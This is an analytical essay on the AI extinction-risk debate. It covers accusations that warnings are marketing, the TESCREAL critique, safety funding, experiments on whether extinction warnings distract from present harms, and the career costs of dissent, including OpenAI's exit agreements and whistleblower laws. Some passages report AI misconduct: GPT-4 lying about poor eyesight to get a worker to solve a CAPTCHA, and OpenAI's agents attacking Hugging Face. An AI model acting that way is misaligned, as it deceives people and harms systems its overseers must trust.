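A warning that a product might destroy humanity can also be a boast about how powerful it is. Bender told the BBC in spring 2026 that such warnings are "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

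The best concrete evidence for this charge is a story about GPT-4. During testing, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story much as OpenAI told it in the model's system card, a document describing its testing and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the human testers' prompts and interventions. The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to frighten anyone, since carelessness could also explain it.

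If fear sold AI, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements, but the ones that Mother Jones (2026) describes are gentle. In one, a ChatGPT user wants a recipe that says "I like you, but want to play it cool", and in another, a parent asks Gemini to help a daughter write a letter. Fear may work better on investors. But even The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), which accepts the theory that talk of danger is marketing, reports that the companies' bankers wanted less of it before the companies sold shares to the public.

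Ahmed (2026) makes another version of the charge in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accusing AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over the rules. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Whether a proposal would have that effect depends on its text, such as whether it exempts small developers.

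Not all of the companies' leaders have pushed for regulation either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund on the accelerationist side. He withdrew the donation partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

Commercial interest can't explain where the fear of superintelligent AI came from, since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion decades before companies sold chatbots. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that people in Silicon Valley imagine a ruthless superintelligence because their own companies are ruthless. In reply, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before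 technology tycoons did. Commercial interest could still explain why companies repeat the theory.

### TESCREAL

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies. They call them TESCREAL, after the initials:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- **Extropianism:** an early, strongly optimistic form of transhumanism that favours open-ended progress.
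- **Singularitarianism:** machines will soon become far more intelligent than people, and people should try to make that go well.
- **Cosmism:** humans and their machine descendants should spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism:** the movement for better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism:** people should do good as effectively as they can.
- **Longtermism:** improving the very distant future is one of the most important moral tasks.

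*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, connects this outlook to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the argument to AI safety. It says that the ideologies offer a choice between utopia and apocalypse, as some religions do, and that fear of the apocalypse drives believers to build superintelligence first.

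Some of the links are easy to document. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in transhumanist circles in the 1990s. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the editor Josh Marshall finds rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists everywhere, both among the people developing AI and among those warning about it.

But if effective altruists and accelerationists have more or less identical visions of the future, as Torres thinks, that shared vision can't explain why only one group expects a catastrophe. It is also a poor explanation of Hinton's views, which changed after he watched language models improve. The non-profit Globaia, which has published short definitions of the seven ideologies, cautions that not everyone associated with them holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

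Gebru and Torres also have an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their paper and explains that they object to building systems whose uses nobody has defined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification. Someone could accept or reject this argument whatever they think of transhumanism.

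### Who pays for the worry?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the research Sacks relied on. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. She put the total at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on managing the risks and realising AI's benefits.

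Funding is concentrated, but Sacks's evidence that this changed public opinion is weak. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the donors' main concerns.

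Money probably influences specialists more than it does the public. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community grew through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Funding can shape opinion in such a community without anyone lying, because a foundation that pays people to study extinction will attract those who already take it seriously, and they will train the next group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a biosecurity researcher who stayed anonymous for fear of losing funding complains that Washington has skipped the research on the question "Is there risk?"

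The donors' interests don't all favour alarm, either. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Safety groups could therefore come to depend on the share prices of the companies they scrutinise. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

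### Is someone manufacturing the doubt?

From the 1950s, tobacco companies spread the idea that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking caused cancer, and used this apparent uncertainty to resist regulation. Fossil-fuel companies later took the same approach to global warming. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the warming while the company publicly cast doubt on it. AI companies have a similar incentive to play down dangers. Doubt about the dangers of superintelligence would be easier to sustain, because nobody can safely run an experiment that would settle the question.

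In 2018 there was little sign of such a campaign. Prominent sceptics weren't buying advertisements, and many were academics with no obvious stake in the companies' profits. By 2026 the dispute involved much more money. According to Curi, Leading the Future still had over $31 million at the end of June and had supported more than 40 candidates from both parties. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the other side.

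Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The bill would have reduced chip makers' sales. The similarity may be a sign of coordination, but it doesn't show who organised it. Because the bill was about exports, the posts are evidence of possible covert lobbying, not of manufactured doubt about extinction.

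The comparison with tobacco fails in an important respect, because tobacco companies denied the danger of their product, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. If executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public, as Coxon claims, the parallel is closer. But then the companies have been understating their fear, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they exaggerate it to sell AI.

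Some people attribute scepticism to psychology rather than money. OODA Loop's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* reproduces the opening of a column by the journalist Casey Newton, who accuses people who call AI fake of taking false comfort in that belief. Perhaps some do, but fear can be gratifying too, since it makes a person's work seem more important.

### When motives are relevant

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. A roofer earns money if a homeowner believes her roof leaks, but it may still leak, and she can check the attic. His financial interest matters if she can't check and has only his word. Adelstein applies the same reasoning to Sacks's charge: the fact that some wealthy people think AI is dangerous "isn't an argument against it".

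So a motive can lower the weight of someone's testimony, but it can't refute an argument that other people can check. The odds calculation for expert endorsements shows how much to lower that weight. The percentages below are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | A warning multiplies the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 60% | 20% | 3 |
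| Gains by warning | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 5% | 6 |

If someone would give a warning whatever the facts, the warning isn't evidence of either danger or safety. People who conclude that AI must be harmless because companies profit from calling it dangerous are wrongly treating such a warning as evidence of safety. Silence can also be informative. If the person who gains by warning says nothing, the odds of danger should fall to 0.4 of what they were (10/25).

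Motives are also a good reason to look for missing evidence, such as the prompts that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 story.

The rule should apply equally to people on every side. Amodei, as a laboratory executive, may gain investors or convenient regulation by raising alarm, but he may also lose customers or bring on regulation he doesn't want. These mixed interests make it hard to say which way he is likely to be biased, let alone how far to discount his estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. If Anthropic publishes an experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it, his shares in the company no longer matter.

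Redwood Research depends on donors who worry about AI, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to its staff's estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Its findings about what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face are easier to verify, at least for people who can see the logs.

Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if governments paused AI development, so his 0% risk estimate deserves less weight too. But his point that a scientist's guess is still a guess is valid regardless of his financial interest.

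Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are selling a book, *The AI Con*, which they discussed with the Californian broadcaster KQED. Yudkowsky and Soares are selling one too. Royalties are tiny next to Nvidia's revenue, but an author who has staked her reputation on a thesis will find it hard to abandon. Hanna describes a sales pitch to managers, teachers, students and workers that they'll fall behind without AI. Anyone can check her description against what companies tell their customers. The fear of falling behind is also much more ordinary than the fear of extinction.

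### Speaking against one's own interest

People give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests, and courts sometimes admit such statements when they would otherwise exclude them as hearsay. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and a warning that leads to strict regulation could make those shares less valuable. Hubinger's public support for Coxon therefore deserves more weight than the same post from someone whose salary depends on people being alarmed about AI.

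How strongly a warning suggests sincerity depends on what the person risked by giving it. One post is unlikely to change a company's valuation, and it may raise the writer's standing among colleagues who share the worry. Regulation could also help a leading company. The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donation took a somewhat clearer risk, because they opposed their own president over money meant to help the industry. Curi also names an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, among the donors to the safety side. His donations make it more likely that he means what he says, but a sincere person can still be wrong about the probability of extinction.

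Sceptics deserve the same allowance. The anonymous researcher in Washington criticised the people who might fund future work, and the fear of losing that funding makes the complaint more credible. But anonymity reduced that risk, and it prevents readers from checking the researcher's other interests.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Others share Bender's complaint about distraction. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that large hypothetical numbers draw attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls such fears "wishful worries" that overshadow urgent problems and help justify leaving control of AGI to a few. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible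 disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Whether the warnings distract people is partly an empirical question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested it with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

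One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks. Other groups read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

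The table shows the main effects of reading the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
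| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and mostly left their concern about immediate harm unchanged or slightly higher. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold after correction and didn't reappear in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that sample. The May and June results differ by more than chance would usually produce.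 Half of the May sample was British, and May participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind while June participants rated them all, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether either difference was responsible.

One reader concludes in a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The reader also objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom", but notes that any bias it shows runs against her finding. Such a bias would make the result a little more credible, as with a statement against interest. Hoes concludes more cautiously, according to the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

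The experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines. They didn't measure the effects of years of coverage, or whether newspapers drop reports on biased software to make room for ones on extinction. They also didn't cover research funding or lawmakers' time, where the complaint is strongest. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between two dangers, even if its members are very worried about both. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to follow grants, hearings and bills over several years and see whether work on present harms shrank as attention to extinction grew.

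Warnings of extinction may also be less effective than both sides assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings had not mobilised the public for long, and that people became more concerned when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote this ten months before the warnings of September 2026, which reached far more people than earlier ones.

### Doomer, accelerationist, denier

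Labels often carry an accusation about motives. "Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament, and people apply it both to Yudkowsky and to researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10%. Some people call themselves accelerationists, but opponents also use the name for anyone who objects to a pause. "Denier" recalls people who reject the evidence for climate change or the Holocaust, so it implies that the matter is settled. The word would fit someone who denied that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, but LeCun accepts that they did and disputes what it means.

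After Coxon's resignation, members of the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But the public was also hearing about escaped models and frightened employees at the time, so the poll can't show whether the attacks backfired, had no effect or kept the figure from going higher.

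There is better evidence that the labels describe people badly. For *AI discourse analyzed*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum collected 400,000 posts from about 740 influential accounts on X, had an AI model summarise each account's views, and sorted the summaries into five main groups. Opponents call both the "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and the "High P(doom)ers" doomers, but the analysis put them in separate groups. Another method might have produced a different number of groups. Bristow and colleagues record how people in one camp explain another camp's concerns. Some AI ethics researchers explain the focus on extinction by saying that elites don't expect AI to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first.

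## What does it cost researchers to hold an unpopular view?

People on every side of the debate say they have risked losing a job, a grant or a few million dollars in shares because of their opinions. Such losses are more serious than being called a doomer or a denier, which a researcher can tolerate. If these people are right, surveys and open letters need more careful reading, because a view that is risky to express will look rarer than it is.

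### Mockery and self-censorship

David Krueger began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because he worried about human extinction. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once superhuman AI existed, Krueger said it would probably consume the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were mad. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he sided with the alarmists on his research group's mailing list. The argument drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, one of his supervisors, who did not yet share his fear.

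Krueger recalls that almost everyone he spoke to in the early years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. By about 2016 people had become polite, but many changed the subject, as they might with a member of a cult. He later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers.

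He can speak reliably about the mockery because he was its target, but less reliably about other people's fears. His career survived, and he is now a professor at the university where he had those arguments. But researchers whose careers did not survive may have left the field, and would be harder to hear from.

Hinton had much less to fear. When he left Google in May 2023, he wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had acted very responsibly, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). But two years later, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he had left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire (transcript by The Singju Post). He chose the timing so that he could speak freely at a conference. He said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety,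 but that "you kind of censor yourself" at a big company, because damaging it feels wrong even if you could get away with it.

Hinton's account describes self-censorship, in which people keep an opinion to themselves without being threatened. It is strong evidence that this happens, since he has no obvious reason to invent it, and it is also evidence that Google did not silence him. He told Bartlett that he could speak openly because he was old and unemployed, whereas a 30-year-old with a mortgage would risk more by doing so.

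Self-censorship can also sustain itself, because researchers who are privately worried may take their colleagues' silence as a sign that nobody else is, and so stay silent too. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was partly an attempt to break such a silence. Its introduction says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the list of signatories should make it common knowledge how many experts share those concerns. Hooker said extinction was a "fringe topic" at ICLR in 2023, but since worried researchers may stay silent, it is hard to know whether this reflected indifference or caution.

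### Criticising the people who fund the field

Critics of the AI safety community describe similar fears. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which draws on transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarian ethics. They considered it the field's most influential approach and objected that it built its moral values into what was supposed to be an analysis of risk. They wanted a wider range of approaches and more democratic control.

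Carla Zoe Cremer described in a forum post how she and Luke Kemp came to publish *Democratising Risk*. The published version was the 28th. More than twenty people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism would be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked them privately for a paper they would not have dared to write.

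Several people who controlled such funding replied under the post. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to fund more criticism of this kind. Another grant-maker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions in any of his decisions. A third said that whoever had predicted that Open Philanthropy would be angry did not speak for it.

Cremer heard the scholars' concerns first-hand, but she named none of the scholars and wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the concerns were warranted. Her post is therefore fairly good evidence that people in the field were afraid of funders, but not that any funder punished anyone. The scholars' warnings and the funders' denials could both be sincere, since fear of losing a grant can stop someone from publishing even if the grant was never in danger.

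The fear is easier to understand given that a researcher who offended a large funder had few others to turn to. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it was for existential risk.

Funders, employers and editors act as gatekeepers when they withhold money, jobs or publication because of a person's views. This is often hard to distinguish from ordinary quality control. One commenter thought the paper was poorly argued and far too broad, with many undefended claims. He agreed that a field is in terrible shape if people lose funding for criticising its dominant ideas, but he thought it perfectly reasonable for them to lose funding for bad criticism. However, the person judging whether the criticism is bad usually holds the ideas being criticised.

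Defenders of effective altruism have asked for other examples of critics who suffered for what they wrote. Critics answer that there will be few examples if people are too frightened to publish. That is true, but it also means a lack of examples could never count against the critics' claim, so settling the dispute requires a different kind of evidence.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Employers can restrict what researchers publish more directly. In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led a small team at Google working on the ethics of AI. With Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that large language models repeat patterns in their training data and over-represent dominant viewpoints. Google was building such models, and her managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it.

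Gebru replied with conditions for doing so, including that Google tell her who had objected to the paper and why. She wrote that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. According to Rappler, Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she left voluntarily.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising its treatment of women and minorities, so the paper may not have been the only cause. But neither side disputes that Google tried to keep its employees' names off a paper criticising a technology it was developing, or that Gebru's job ended in the argument that followed. This case of gatekeeping is therefore better documented than Cremer and Kemp's, even if Google's complaint about quality was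 sincere.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's exit agreements, because documents exist and the company has confirmed the main facts. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Willison (2024) reproduces the central passage. The promise was for life, and even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

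OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said in the reply, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then obtained more documents. According to Gizmodo, Altman had reportedly signed some that contained the provisions, and some employees had been given only a week to decide.

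Altman could have signed without reading the clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and he made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Those facts are reasons to treat his claim with some caution, but not to doubt that the agreements existed.

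Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It apologised and released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, was one of the people who had refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. If OpenAI's letter was accurate, he did not lose it, but he could not have known that when he refused. Nobody has published a count of the people who signed and then kept quiet.

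In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies for four things:

- an end to agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- a culture in which employees can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
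- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. Four people are a tiny sample, but their choice to stay anonymous when speaking openly might have hurt them is better evidence than a general statement that employees are afraid.

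Two years later, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and so did many of their bosses. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. By July 2026, then, employees could say without contradicting their managers that AI might soon advance too fast to control.

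This does not show that the signatories could safely criticise their managers. They accused no company of anything, and Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Coxon resigned so that he could accuse his employer, which he did that September, though several colleagues backed him and kept their jobs.

### What the law protects

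In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody can prove whether this was retaliation. Outsiders would be equally wrong to treat the case as a proven punishment or to dismiss it.

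Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report a crime or another specific violation. They may not protect someone who reports a dangerous AI system, because building one may not be illegal. California tried to fill part of this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on advanced AI. Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a broader federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The table draws on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), Sayidali and colleagues, and Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

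| | SB 53 (California, enacted) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal, proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law |
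| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | None |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, with no mention of back pay or damages | Full remedies, and no forced arbitration |

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers much smaller disasters than the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues' experts considered, but Luskin still thinks the threshold is too high. An employee who suspects a danger has to work out whether it could kill 50 people before she knows whether the law protects her. She can also report that the company has broken SB 53, for example by not publishing its safety framework, without showing that anyone might die. Sayidali and colleagues leave out this option when they describe the threshold.

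Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for weakening the safeguards.

An employee has this protection if she goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the problem, but not if she goes to journalists or the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee needs only to believe in good faith that there is a danger, and the developer must tell her every month what it is doing about her report. SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon, because he worked on training models rather than assessing their risks and took his complaint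 to X. California's older rules against wrongful dismissal, which Luskin thinks are easier to use, might have given him some protection.

Grassley introduced his bill in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed them by August, when Sayidali and colleagues were writing.

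These laws protect people who report danger. They do little for an employee who thinks her company exaggerates the danger, or for someone in Gebru's position who studies bias in language models. Those employees have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### LeCun's departure from Meta

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta after twelve years to start a company to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, for instance from video. He had long argued that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them. That summer Meta had put Alexandr Wang, a much younger executive, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory, and LeCun had begun reporting to him. In a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, LeCun said he supposed some people at Meta would rather he stopped calling language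 models a dead end.

LeCun's technical dissent may have reduced his influence at Meta, although he left on good enough terms to announce that Meta would be a partner of his new company. He has not given his scepticism about extinction risk as a reason for leaving, and it would be a strange one, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017. Sceptics are more likely to suffer for their view where people worried about extinction control the funding. The anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington feared this, but the complaint is again evidence only of the fear, not that it came true.

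LeCun's move is also an example of selection, in which people join groups that agree with them and leave groups that don't. The founders of Anthropic did the same when they left OpenAI, partly over how to develop AI safely. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 40 are worried about extinction, and 20 of those 40 leave for a more cautious competitor. The share of worried researchers falls from 40% to 25% (20 of the remaining 80), though nobody has changed their mind, kept quiet or been punished. Both laboratories now look more united than the field is. Selection may do an individual very little harm, but it makes dissent inside each group rarer, and so probably more uncomfortable for the dissenters who stay.

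### Why these cases give no rate

Testimony can show that something has happened, but not how often. After May 2024 nobody could reasonably claim that AI companies never tried to stop former employees from criticising them. But nobody knows how many people voiced an unpopular view and suffered nothing. Ten credible reports of punishment would mean a rate of 50% if 20 people had spoken up, but 0.5% if 2,000 had. The number of reports could also be too low, because frightened people keep quiet, or too high, because someone who lost a job for other reasons may blame her opinions.

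To measure how often voicing an unpopular view harms a researcher's career, a study would have to start with a random sample of people in the field rather than with complaints. It could draw names from conference papers, laboratories and grant applications, and ask people in confidence what they think about extinction risk, what they believe their colleagues think, and whether they have stated their own view in public. It would then follow everyone's jobs and grants for several years and compare people who voiced an unpopular view with people who held the same view but kept quiet.

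Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of the silent group and 8% of the outspoken group lose a job or a grant. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055 people

Grace and colleagues had a 15% response rate, at which finding 2,110 participants would take about 14,000 invitations. The actual number would be much higher, since most people don't hold an unpopular view.

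Outspoken people may also differ from silent ones in other ways, such as being more eminent or more abrasive. An experiment could control for this by asking reviewers who had agreed to take part in a study of grant decisions to score applications that were identical except for one line about the applicant's public position. The line would say, at random, that she expects extinction, that she calls the idea absurd, or that she has said nothing. The differences in scores would measure gatekeeping by those reviewers against either view.

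People may not admit to self-censorship even in a confidential survey, so researchers can estimate it with a list experiment instead. Half of the participants see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have kept quiet about my views on AI risk to protect my career". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% have kept quiet, and no one has had to admit it directly. With 1,000 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be about plus or minus nine percentage points.

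## How do scientific assessments and conference programmes handle disagreement about AI risk?

Researchers who keep quiet about an unpopular view can't expect anyone to record it, but speaking up may not be enough. Ministers and journalists learn much of what experts think about AI risk from official assessments, and researchers meet unfamiliar arguments at conferences. The people who write those assessments and plan those conferences therefore help decide whether a minority view reaches these audiences.

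### Who has the last word in the International AI Safety Report?

In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition:

1. Each participating government nominates one expert to an advisory panel.
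2. The Chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
3. The advisory panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts.
4. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they can't, the Chair decides.
5. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Bengio therefore has the final say, including on the wording. According to the UK government (2025), the writers followed these rules for the January 2025 edition. The rules were due for review before the next edition, but when officials updated the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice in July 2025, its summary of the rules still included the option of recording dissent.

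Bengio has put the risk of catastrophe at about 20%, so it is fair to ask whether he should have the final say on how to describe it. But he included people who disagree with him. Hinton and Russell are senior advisers to the 2026 edition, but so is Narayanan, and Kapoor belongs to the writing group. Reviewers came from the leading AI companies and dozens of civil society organisations.

Only the governments' nominees have the option in step 5. If Narayanan or Kapoor objected to a sentence about loss of control, the 2024 rules gave them no right to a footnote. In the 2026 edition, the list of contributors, the account of the process and the disclaimer name no dissenter. Bengio and colleagues state that the text "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of any individual contributor or of any government. This keeps readers from assuming that every contributor endorses the whole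 text, but readers who see Hinton and Narayanan listed on the same page can't tell which sentences either of them rejects.

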